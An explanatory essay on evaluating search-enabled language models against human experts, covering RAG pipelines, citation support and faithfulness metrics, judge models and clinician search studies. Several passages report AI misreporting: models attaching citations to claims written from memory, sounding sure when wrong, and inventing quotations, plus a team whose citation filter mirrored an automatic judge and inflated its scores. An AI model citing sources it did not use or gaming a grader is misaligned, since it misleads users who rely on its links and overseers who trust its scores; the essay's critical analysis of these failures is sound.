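# Judging language models with search as one would judge a human expert with internet access

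## How a language model with search works, and what the comparison with an expert claims

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which small piece of text comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Without search, it answers questions from what training has stored in its numerical weights, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. Most chatbots can now also look things up before they answer, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A system fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its input. The phrase "model with search" covers any language model that does this, whether the documents come from a fixed collection or the open web.

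A doctor or lawyer who consults references before giving advice does something that looks similar, and people have begun to argue from the resemblance. In mid-2026 a fact-checker at the magazine WIRED cited a finding that AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time. The futurist Anders Sandberg asked whether any of the research had compared this with human error on the same task. The figure comes from early 2025, when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI tools excerpts from news articles and, as Fortune (2025) reported, asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A journalist with the same excerpt and an ordinary search engine would presumably get some of these wrong too. Sandberg's question is fair, because a 60% error rate is far worse than human performance if people miss 5%, but fairly close to it if they miss 50%.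 Even if the two rates turned out equal, what followed would depend on what the comparison with a human expert is meant to show.

### One question, step by step

Take the question "When did we go to the moon?", which OpenAI uses as an example in the guide to its retrieval service.

The system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. It first cuts its documents into passages, or "chunks". Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* puts the usual size at no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A file-search tool from OpenAI uses 800 tokens by default, and neighbouring chunks overlap by 400, so a sentence at a boundary will probably appear whole in at least one of them. Chunks can lose context when they are separated from their document. For example, a chunk that reports 3% revenue growth over the previous quarter may not name the company or the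 quarter. To fix this, Anthropic has a model write a note of 50 to 100 tokens that places each chunk in its document, and attaches the note before indexing. For a collection under about 200,000 tokens, some 500 pages, Anthropic points out that a developer can skip all of this and give the model the whole collection.

Next, an embedding model, a smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (256 by default in OpenAI's tool). The numbers work like coordinates, and texts with similar meanings end up near one another. The model also turns the question into a vector, and the system measures how close it is to each passage's vector. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other.

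OpenAI scores three passages against the moon question, by keywords and by meaning. One dates the first lunar landing to July 1969. It shares only the word "the" with the question, so it gets 0% for keywords, but 65% for meaning. A sentence that names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 27% for keywords and 43% for meaning. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake gets 40% for keywords, so a search by keywords alone would rank it first, but it gets only 28% for meaning.

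Keyword search works better for some other questions. If someone asks about "Error code TS-999", an embedding search may return pages about error codes in general, while a keyword search looks for that exact string. The standard keyword method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for document length. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. Some also rewrite the question before searching. For example, OpenAI's service turns a polite request for the height of the main office building into "primary office building height".

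The merged list is still long and rough, so a reranking model compares each passage directly with the question and gives it a new score. Anthropic reranked 150 passages and kept 20. This step comes late because it takes so much computation. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the record of a research seminar held in September 2025, cite an estimate that reranking with a language model takes about 100,000 times as much energy as BM25. The extra computation does seem to improve retrieval. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 passages fell from 5.7% to 1.9% after the company added the explanatory notes, keyword search and reranking. Anthropic is a vendor testing its own method, but academic work has found a similar benefit. Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables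 expert-level retrieval*, tested three retrieval methods on a database of wildlife conservation research, and the one that combined keywords, vectors and a reranker performed substantially better than the other two.

The system then adds the passages that passed the filter to the prompt, the text the model receives, alongside the question. If the filter was lax, the moon cake passage may be included too, and irrelevant passages can distract a model.

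Finally, the model writes its answer. In a sample from Anthropic, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", gets back a Wikipedia page, and writes a sentence giving his date and place of birth, with a citation. An answer to the moon question might read "Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969", with a link to the first passage. The date would come from that passage. The name "Apollo 11" isn't in any of the three passages, so it would come from parametric knowledge, even though the link would follow the whole sentence.

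### Models that run their own searches

The sequence above runs once, in a fixed order. Microsoft still offers web search that works roughly this way. The model forwards the user's question to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, without any planning. Newer models can manage the search themselves. OpenAI says its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, can run a search, open a page, and look for something within the page. The model reads what comes back and adjusts its next query, and a long run can take several minutes. The moon question doesn't need this, but a question such as "How many of the people who walked on the moon are still alive?" does, because the system has to find the names before it can look up each one.

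The resemblance to a person doing research is strongest here. Claude, Anthropic's model, can write and run code that filters search results before they reach the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Anthropic's product announcement *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* quotes a product lead at the question-and-answer company Quora, who says the model "behaves like an actual researcher". Praise from a satisfied customer in a product announcement is weak evidence of quality, but it shows how naturally people make the comparison.

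The procedure differs from a researcher's in some ways that users may not see. Columbia Journalism Review explains that live search is slow and expensive, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions call for it. They do not disclose how the routing works, and it can misclassify a question about recent events as one that training data will cover. The company that deploys a model can also limit its searches to a list of up to 100 websites, or turn off live access and leave only stored copies. OpenAI also notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites. Hagen and colleagues observe that search engines were developed for human users, and that their result pages and quality measures may not suit a program.

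### The 2020 design and the open-book exam

The term RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a language model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to an index of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

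$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where *z* is a retrieved passage and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the answer. For each of the top passages, the system takes the weight that the retriever gives the passage, multiplies it by the probability that the model would write this answer with the passage in front of it, and adds up the results. Several passages that each lend an answer some support can thus outweigh one that points elsewhere. The pipeline in the moon example drops this weighting and puts all the chosen passages into one prompt.

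Lewis and colleagues compared their system with "closed-book" models, which answer using only the knowledge stored in their parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the best closed-book model had 11 billion parameters and matched the reference answer 36.6% of the time. Their much smaller "open-book" model, which could retrieve passages from Wikipedia, reached 44.5%. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, it still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, while a system that can only copy text from passages would score zero. When writing about Hemingway, the model used a retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* but relied on it very little to finish the title, which the same kind of model without retrieval could complete from memory.

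The exam vocabulary caught on. In IBM Research's *What is retrieval-augmented generation?*, Luis Lastras, the laboratory's director of language technologies, described RAG as "the difference between an open-book and a closed-book exam". The comparison correctly describes where the answer comes from, but it claims little about how far the answer can be trusted. A student can still fail an open-book exam, and nobody acts on exam answers before someone has marked them. Lastras also likened a language model to an overeager junior employee who blurts out an answer before checking the facts, which suggests that the model needs supervision. Comparing the model to an expert claims much more, because people act on what experts tell them.

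### Four premises

Spelled out, the comparison with an expert is an argument with four premises:

1. A model with search answers from sources it has consulted together with knowledge of its own, as an expert does.
2. People judge experts on the answers they give under working conditions, and not on what they can recall unaided.
3. People allow experts some errors.
4. People rely on experts without checking every source behind the advice.

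The claim that a model draws on both sources and stored knowledge describes the system well. The 11.8% result and the half-remembered Hemingway title show a model using both together. The claim fails whenever the routing doesn't trigger a search, since the user then gets a closed-book answer from a product that advertises search. The way the system works also can't establish that the model does this "as an expert does", because an expert is supposed to know which sources to believe.

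Iyer and colleagues built a study on the idea, close to common sense, that experts should be tested with their references open. Six people from the team that compiles the conservation database each answered 45 multiple-choice questions and linked to the database page they had used. Testing them without the database would have produced a result nobody needs. The models answered the same questions under six conditions, ranging from closed-book to an "oracle" condition in which the researchers supplied the document containing the answer.

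A score for a model "with sources" means little until one knows which sources it had. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, tested fifteen models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had covered. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 with curated evidence and 0.27 without it. But the curated evidence consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Human fact-checkers rarely start with a summary of the verdict, and the 0.90 reflects how well a model can use the right page more than how likely it is to find one.

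Some tolerance of error is unavoidable, if only because experts disagree. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* mentions a preliminary study in which an early-2025 version of the chatbot Grok agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Grok's result looks much worse beside a perfect score than beside that 64%. Still, these figures can't settle whether Grok was nearly as accurate as the fact-checkers, because two people can agree and both be wrong.

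The comparison with an expert becomes contentious when it extends to relying on advice without checking it. IBM Research describes being able to see the model's sources and check its claims as a main benefit of RAG, and Lastras wants users to compare the answer with the original. People don't do this with an expert they trust. But Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can take up the hours the tool was meant to save, and that a polished answer encourages people to assume it is correct. If every answer needs a full check, there is much less reason to ask the model. Still, wanting to skip the check is not evidence that skipping it is safe. Axios also describes a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented.

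### Three conclusions that people run together

The first conclusion people draw from these premises is that a model should be tested with its tools on. This conclusion depends only on the premises about how the model answers and how people judge experts, and it is hard to dispute. If people use a product with search, testing the model without search doesn't measure the product they use.

The next claim is that the model's errors should be measured against human errors on the same task, not against perfection. Iyer and colleagues adopt this aim when they write of systems with "comparable or lower levels of error than humans". The claim depends on the premise about tolerated errors, and applying it requires an actual human score. Someone can accept testing the model with tools on and still object to this standard. A person who regards a model with search as a kind of library catalogue, for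 example, will want it to do better than people, because a catalogue that sent readers to the wrong shelf as often as a tired librarian does would be a bad catalogue.

The strongest conclusion is that one should trust the model's answer as one would trust an expert's. The four premises together do not establish this. The fourth is that people rely on experts without checking everything, which does not show that they are right to. An expert might deserve that trust because of training, a record of past advice, or the risk of losing a licence. Anyone who wants to extend the same trust to a model has to show that these reasons also apply to the model, or offer different ones.

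One can therefore accept the rule about testing and reject the conclusion about trust. The WIRED fact-checker's 60% figure is an example. The Tow Center tested search products with their search working, in line with the comparison with an expert, and anyone who cites the result as a warning is using a test with tools on as a reason for distrust. Sandberg's question is about the standard of comparison, so a good answer could make the 60% look better or worse but wouldn't settle the question of trust.

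Even if a model and an expert made the same number of errors, they might not deserve equal trust. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get five wrong. The first marks ten answers as doubtful, and all five mistakes are among them, so her client can catch every mistake by checking those ten and take the other 90 on her word. The second sounds equally sure throughout, so his client must check all 100 to get the same protection. The early-2025 tools resembled the second adviser in this respect. Columbia Journalism Review found that most of them rarely used phrases such as "it's possible" when they were wrong.

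## What can be wrong with an answer that cites sources

When an answer cites sources, "wrong" can mean several things, so people may disagree about which answers are wrong. The example of the two advisers left this out by treating five answers as simply wrong. Suppose a model writes that Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969 and links the sentence to the passage about moon cakes. The claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it. Some studies count false claims and others count links that don't support the sentence they follow, and headline writers can call either one an error rate.

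### Four properties that come apart

At least four things can be right or wrong about a claim with a citation:

- The claim is correct if it is true of the world, whatever the cited source contains.
- The claim is supported if the cited source bears it out, whether or not the source is right.
- The citation is faithful if the model in fact drew the claim from that source, and did not write it from memory and attach a link afterwards.
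- The source deserves belief if someone who knew who wrote it, when and how would rely on it for the purpose at hand.

In the moon cake example, the claim is correct but the link doesn't support it. The opposite case is more dangerous. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a model accurately repeats a falsehood from a bad page, the answer is wrong even though the citation supports it. A reader who follows the link finds the claim there and becomes more confident in something false.

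Wallat and colleagues use a question about the capital of Germany to distinguish support from faithfulness. The model has two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's nightlife. It may take the answer from the first document and cite it. Or it may already have the answer, look for a document that agrees, and cite the same one. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened. If the model only matches the word "Berlin", it may cite the nightlife page instead. The reverse also happens when a model draws a claim from a page but misreads it. The link then shows where the claim came from, but the page doesn't support it. Wallat and colleagues make support part of their definition of a faithful citation, but misreadings are easier to describe if the two stay separate.

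A reliable source may not support the claim it is cited for. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hard questions for testing models, gives the example of a model that cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions. The paper exists and the model had its details right. But the model described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when they were meant to have answers that would not change over time. An answer can also cite a source that fully supports its claim but is unreliable, such as a joke website.

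In the remaining pairs, one property can also hold without the other, though the cases are less obvious. A respected medical guideline deserves belief but may give an outdated dose, while an anonymous forum post happens to give the right one. A model that copies a wrong date from a page and links to that page has cited faithfully, but a model that remembers the right date and then finds a page to match has not. If a model takes a claim from the forum post but links to a government page that agrees with it, the claim may be true and the link leads to an excellent source that supports it, but the reader can't see that the model relied on a forum. A link to the forum post would show this, though it would look worse.

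*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, starts with a more basic question, whether the source exists at all. The next questions are whether the source supports the claim, and then whether it is adequate for the user's situation, given its study design, date, population and institutional authority. Whether a source deserves belief therefore depends partly on how it is used, since a good trial in adults may be a poor basis for a child's dose.

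An answer can also pass on all four counts and still leave out what the reader most needed. Evaluators usually score such omissions separately. For example, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one check for whether an answer covers the key facts and another for whether each sentence matches its cited document. The paper covers the 2025 round of a long-running competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supports.

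### Which of these people check in an expert

People mostly check whether a doctor or lawyer is correct, and they check indirectly. Examiners test candidates before they practise, and patients notice later whether the treatment worked. Hardly any patients ask for sources. Editors, referees and opposing counsel sometimes check whether a source supports a claim, with good reason, because human authors misreport their sources too. Clients pay experts partly to judge which sources to believe.

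Almost nobody checks faithfulness. Suppose a doctor has known a dose for twenty years and looks up a reference only because the letter needs one. That is what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, and nobody minds it because the doctor's memory is based on training and practice.

So the comparison with an expert gives no reason to demand all four properties of a model, but faithfulness matters for a separate reason. Once a reader has opened a page and found the claim there, it hardly matters how the model arrived at it. For a reader who opens nothing, the links are reassuring only if they show that the model took the claim from the pages and not from memory. Faithfulness therefore matters most to people who don't check, and the comparison with an expert is meant to justify not checking. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give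 no citation.

Unfaithful citation is hard to test for. A tester can change the relevant fact in the document and see whether the answer, or the evidence it rests on, changes too. They can also add irrelevant documents and see whether the citations change. Wallat and colleagues found signs of unfaithful citation in one model this way. Both tests require control over what the model receives, which users of a commercial product don't have.

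### What it takes for a source to support a claim

Support is the most carefully defined of the four. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

The statement first has to make sense by itself. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the model replies "he was 25 years old", a grader must expand the reply to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The Wikipedia passage in the example gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) but not his age. The claim still counts as supported because readers can calculate his age from the two dates.

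Other inferences are less secure. A source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a grader needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues note that such background knowledge varies from person to person, so two careful graders could disagree without either making a mistake.

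The test is designed to leave the truth of the claim and the quality of the source to other measures. For example, the claim that the earth is flat passes if the source is a pamphlet by people who believe it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into two numbers, which they used to audit four AI search products:

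$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

They hold that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *T*fs is the number that fully support their statement. *T*ps counts some of the citations that support only part of their statement. For example, the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels" might cite one source for cardiovascular health and another for cholesterol. Both count toward *T*ps because together they support the whole sentence. Without this rule, a system would lose points for combining sources.

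Answers should be scored on both recall and precision because either is easy to inflate on its own. A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

Consider an answer with ten claims, of which nine are true. Eight of the ten carry one citation each, and six of those eight citations support their claim. Then

$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{9}{10} = 90\%, \quad \text{recall} = \tfrac{6}{10} = 60\%, \quad \text{precision} = \tfrac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

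Someone writing about this answer could accurately report an error rate of 10%, 25% or 40%, but none of these figures shows where the false claim is. If it is one of the six supported claims, the model found it on a page that is wrong, and a reader who checks every link will still believe it. If it is one of the other four, a reader who accepts only supported claims will avoid it but will also reject three true ones.

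Human grading is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the two measures in a benchmark called ALCE. They used an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Write φ(*premise*, *statement*) = 1 if it decides that the premise implies the statement, and 0 if not. A statement *s* with a set of citations *C* has a recall of 1 if *C* is not empty and

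$$\phi(\text{concat}(C), s) = 1$$

where "concat" means that the cited passages are joined into one text. The benchmark averages this over the statements in an answer. A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}), s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. This rule is a little too harsh on sentences that contain two claims. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that if one source covers the whole sentence and another covers half of it, the rule counts the second as irrelevant, even though it is a reasonable citation.

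The cycling sentence gets full marks from Liu and colleagues and from ALCE, but later evaluations would score it lower. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave half a point for partial support, so the sentence would score 50%. Under the rule in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a sentence counts only if each cited document fully supports it alone, so this one would score 0%. Hagen and colleagues describe the evaluation of these systems as still exploratory, and the range of scores for this one sentence supports that description.

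High citation scores don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues got almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result in full and citing it, so they rely on separate measures of fluency and correctness to catch such tricks. When Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied well-cited material about biological evolution instead. Across the four products they tested, citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Four products is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a system can raise its citation precision by copying.

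### Rates per claim and rates per answer

Suppose one claim in nine fails, by whichever standard, and each answer contains five claims. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five claims hold up is (8/9)⁵, so the share of answers with at least one failure is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^5 \approx 0.45$$

The same system fails on 11% of its claims and 45% of its answers. If each answer contained ten claims, the system would fail on 69% of its answers.

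In practice, errors cluster, which lowers the share of answers that contain a failure. A model will probably get several things wrong in an answer about an obscure subject it knows little about, and nothing wrong in an answer about a familiar one. In the extreme case, where every claim in an answer is bad if any is, only 11% of answers would contain a failure.

Medical answers from early 2024 seem to fall between these extremes. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that around 30% of the statements GPT-4 made with search lacked support, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Answers averaged 4.6 statements in a sample used to check their method. If each statement in an answer of that length failed independently, about 80% of answers would contain an unsupported statement. Clustering of unsupported statements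 in the same answers may not explain the whole gap between 80% and nearly half, because the sample seems to come from GPT-4 without search and because uneven answer lengths would also lower the expected share.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, looked for a narrower kind of clustering, in which one error makes the next more likely. They had GPT-4o write biographies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and a negligible one between claims further apart. When they planted an error in the opening sentence and let the model continue, the later sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). This doesn't contradict the medical result, because their correlation measures each error against the average for its own answer and so can't show whether some answers are worse than others throughout.

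Length also affects the share of claims that are correct. In the same study, that share fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could reliably recall. A system that writes more will tend to look worse by both measures, even if it can recall just as many facts.

Published averages sometimes mix error rates per claim with error rates per answer. Fan and colleagues count failed claims for legal, medical and research questions, but failed answers for programming questions, where a single invented function is enough to fail an answer. Their overall rate averages all four subjects. This matters when comparing a model with a human expert, because a human error rate per citation can't be compared with a model's error rate per answer until one is converted into the other, and the conversion depends on how much the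 errors cluster in the same answers.

### How the grading works

Liu and colleagues employed 34 people, who took about four minutes to grade each answer with citations. The organizers of the RAGTIME track needed 25,032 judgments. This is a lot of work, and many studies now use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes proposals to replace entailment models with language models as judges, but still treats human grading as the gold standard.

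The judge, or another model working with it, first splits the answer into claims. For example, a sentence from the medical study gives the rate of iron-overload disease among carriers of a certain gene variant as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women, which makes two claims. Models do this well. A doctor who checked 330 claims from Wu and colleagues found that all of them appeared in the original answers and that the model had missed only six others. Fan and colleagues' program found three valid claims that both of their human graders had missed.

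The next step is to fetch evidence, and methods differ a good deal in how they do it. One widely used method is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and sends Google five queries about each remaining claim. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the original, according to *HalluLens* (2025)) then decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE doesn't start from the answer's own citations, so it is closer to a test of whether claims are correct than of whether the cited sources support them. It also uses only snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each link.

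HalluHard's judge starts from the citation and searches for up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence. It downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, so it can access the full text but doesn't assess all of it at once. It then checks whether the reference exists as cited and whether the source supports the content. A claim that fails either check counts as a "hallucination", as does one that is only partially supported. The roughly 30% rate that Fan and colleagues report for the best model they tested therefore includes some true claims.

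Snippets can miss the passage that supports a claim. In one HalluHard example, a model claimed that leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, could contribute to a rare decay, and it cited a review article. The snippets described the article only in general terms, so SAFE rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge, which had the full text, found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim. Missing context like this explained about half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong.

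### How often judges agree with people

To check their judge, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to grade ten answers to research questions. The answers contained about 120 claims, and grading them took around ten hours. The researchers compared the automatic judges with the labels on which the two postgraduates reached consensus.

| Comparison | Does the reference exist as cited? | Does the source support the content? |
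|---|---|---|
| One human grader and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, the full-text judge does best of the three automatic methods, but the sample is only 120 claims. The margin of error on its 87.9% is about six points either way, and probably more, since the claims come from only ten answers. The judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims. Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies and found 84.5% agreement with the majority of three human graders, so SAFE's figure in the table looks about right.

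Many of the disagreements are about how closely a claim must match its source. In one case, a model credited the psychologist Carol Dweck with advice on guiding students through difficult problems, and added sample questions for a physics class. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the questions aren't in Dweck's book, but the human graders accepted it because the idea is. The two graders disagreed with each other in the same way over other claims, where one wanted the source's exact terms and the other accepted the same idea in different words. A better judge model can't settle these disagreements, because someone has to choose how strict the standard should be.

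A much larger comparison by Thakur and colleagues found lower agreement. They collected about 11,000 human judgments on answers from 45 systems and had GPT-4o grade the same sentences as fully, partly or not supported. When people graded from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. It was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for people. On another set of topics, where the human graders could see GPT-4o's label, agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may come from people deferring to the label. The same may be true of the human who reviewed 100 of HalluHard's legal verdicts and agreed with 86% of those about content.

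The human graders made many mistakes in the cases where they disagreed with GPT-4o. Another person regraded 537 of these cases and sided with GPT-4o about half the time, and with the original grader only about a third of the time. Some graders had missed statements in the middle of a passage. Others had marked a claim as supported when the passage didn't support it, perhaps because they knew the claim was true. A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more often, but this is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than the human's verdict because two models may make the same mistakes.

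A judge model also becomes less useful once developers design systems around how it grades. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports on its team's entries, which filtered their citations with a method that overlapped the automatic judge's procedure. That judge scored all the team's variants between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. In a different track, where people did the grading, the team's variants scored between 0.59 and 0.80.

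### What grading error does to small differences

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share *a* of the good claims and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the bad ones. If a system's true failure rate is *e*, the judge will report

$$e' = e(1-b) + (1-e)a$$

If *a* and *b* are both 12%, roughly the rate at which HalluHard's judge disagreed with people about content, a system that fails on 10% of its claims will appear to fail on 19.6%, and one that fails on 14% will appear to fail on 22.6%. The lower rate nearly doubles because most claims are good, so even a small share of false alarms adds many apparent failures. The gap between the systems also shrinks from four percentage points to three.

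Grading more claims will show which of two systems is better if the judge treats both alike, but it may not. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which are harder to fetch and read. Suppose two systems both fail on 10% of their claims. The judge wrongly accepts 12% of the bad claims from each, but wrongly rejects 12% of the good claims from one and 16% from the other. The reported failure rates will be 19.6% and 23.2%. The 3.6-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain.

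Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human graders ranked the 45 systems similarly. The rank correlation was above 0.79, which means that they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. That is enough agreement to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to choose between two near the top.

Comparing a language model with human experts means comparing two absolute failure rates, so a ranking is not enough. If a judge model adds nearly ten percentage points to the language model's failure rate, while the human rate comes from a study in which people graded by a looser rule, the language model will look worse even if the two are equally good. The remedy is to grade the expert's answers the same way, without telling the grader who wrote them.

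## How often human experts are right when they look things up

Comparing language models with human experts requires knowing how often the experts are wrong, and most of the direct evidence on that comes from medicine. Since at least 2000, researchers have asked clinicians questions, let them search for answers, and then asked the same questions again. The clinicians usually do better after searching, though some change a right answer to a wrong one.

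### 440 searches by primary care physicians

*Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the larger experiments. About 110 primary care physicians answered 14 yes/no questions, nearly all about treatment. For example, they were asked whether varenicline is better than bupropion at helping people stop smoking (it is), and whether patients with asthma should double their usual dose of inhaled steroids as a first step when symptoms flare up (they shouldn't). The answer key came from systematic reviews, which pool the research on a question. The researchers had dropped draft questions that the doctors who tested them found too easy, too hard or controversial.

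From memory, the physicians got 62% right. Each then used PubMed, the US government's search engine for medical research, to look into four of the questions, two they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, without being told which. They could open the abstracts of the first 20 results and try again with other search terms. Half of the searches went through a filter that favours sound trials, which made no significant difference. Then everyone answered all 14 questions again.

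The share of correct answers on the searched questions rose from 50%, which the study's design had fixed in advance, to 60%. In about 9% of searches, a right answer became a wrong one. Only half of the searches began with a right answer, so the risk of losing one was about twice as high. On PubMed's ordinary search screen, the physicians began with 111 right answers and 109 wrong ones. They changed 21 of the right answers to wrong ones (19%) and corrected 45 of the wrong ones (41%).

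Some of these changes would have happened without a search. On the questions they didn't look up, the physicians switched away from 44 of 746 right answers (6%) and corrected 35 of 368 wrong ones (just under 10%). Presumably they had been guessing at some of these. Searching made both kinds of change three or four times as common.

The ten-point gain also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If a share *p* of answers is right before the search, and searching loses a share *l* of the right answers and corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones, the share that is right afterwards is

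$$p' = p(1-l) + (1-p)\,r$$

For the two search screens together, *l* is about 18% and *r* about 39%. With *p* at 50%, the formula gives the 60% that McKibbon and colleagues observed. But the physicians actually started at 62%, and from there the same rates would take them only to about 65%. If they had started above roughly 68%, searching would have lowered their accuracy. This is a rough calculation, because *l* and *r* probably vary with the person and the question. For example, a physician who knows a subject well is presumably less likely to abandon a right answer about it.

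### Similar experiments with other clinicians

In an earlier study, *Effectiveness of clinician-selected electronic information resources*, McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) let 23 primary care physicians choose two multiple-choice questions each and search wherever they liked. The physicians spent an average of 13 minutes on the two questions. Of their 46 answers, 18 were right before the search and 19 afterwards, because they corrected six answers and changed five from right to wrong. The physicians had a keen interest in evidence-based medicine, according to Preddie's (2008) review of the study, *Clinician‐selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*, so one might have expected them to search well. With so few answers, though, the gain could easily have been five instead of one.

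In *Do online information retrieval systems help experienced clinicians answer clinical questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) found a much larger benefit. They collected 600 answers to eight clinical scenarios from 75 hospital doctors, family doctors and senior nurses in Australia. The clinicians had about ten minutes per question and could search six sources, five of which summarized the evidence for them (Lau, Coiera and colleagues, 2010, *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*). For two of the eight questions, the expected answer was that the evidence conflicts.

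*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) summarizes two experiments in which William Hersh and colleagues tested students. In the first, the share of correct answers rose by 31 percentage points after searching, but the students had an hour and some of the questions were exam-style. In the second, the gain was 14 points overall and only three among the nursing students.

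The last two columns below are calculated from the published totals. They show the share of initially right answers that became wrong after searching and the share of initially wrong answers that the searchers corrected.

| Experiment | Who searched | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues (2000) | Medical and nursing students | 45% | 76% | 10% | 64% |
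| Hersh and colleagues (2002) | Medical and nurse practitioner students | 32% | 46% | 33% | 36% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Doctors and senior nurses | 29% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | Primary care physicians | 39% | 41% | 28% | 21% |
| McKibbon and colleagues | Primary care physicians | 50% | 60% | 18% | 39% |

In four of the five experiments, the searchers left more than half of their wrong answers uncorrected. The share of right answers that they changed to wrong ones varied a good deal but was never trivial.

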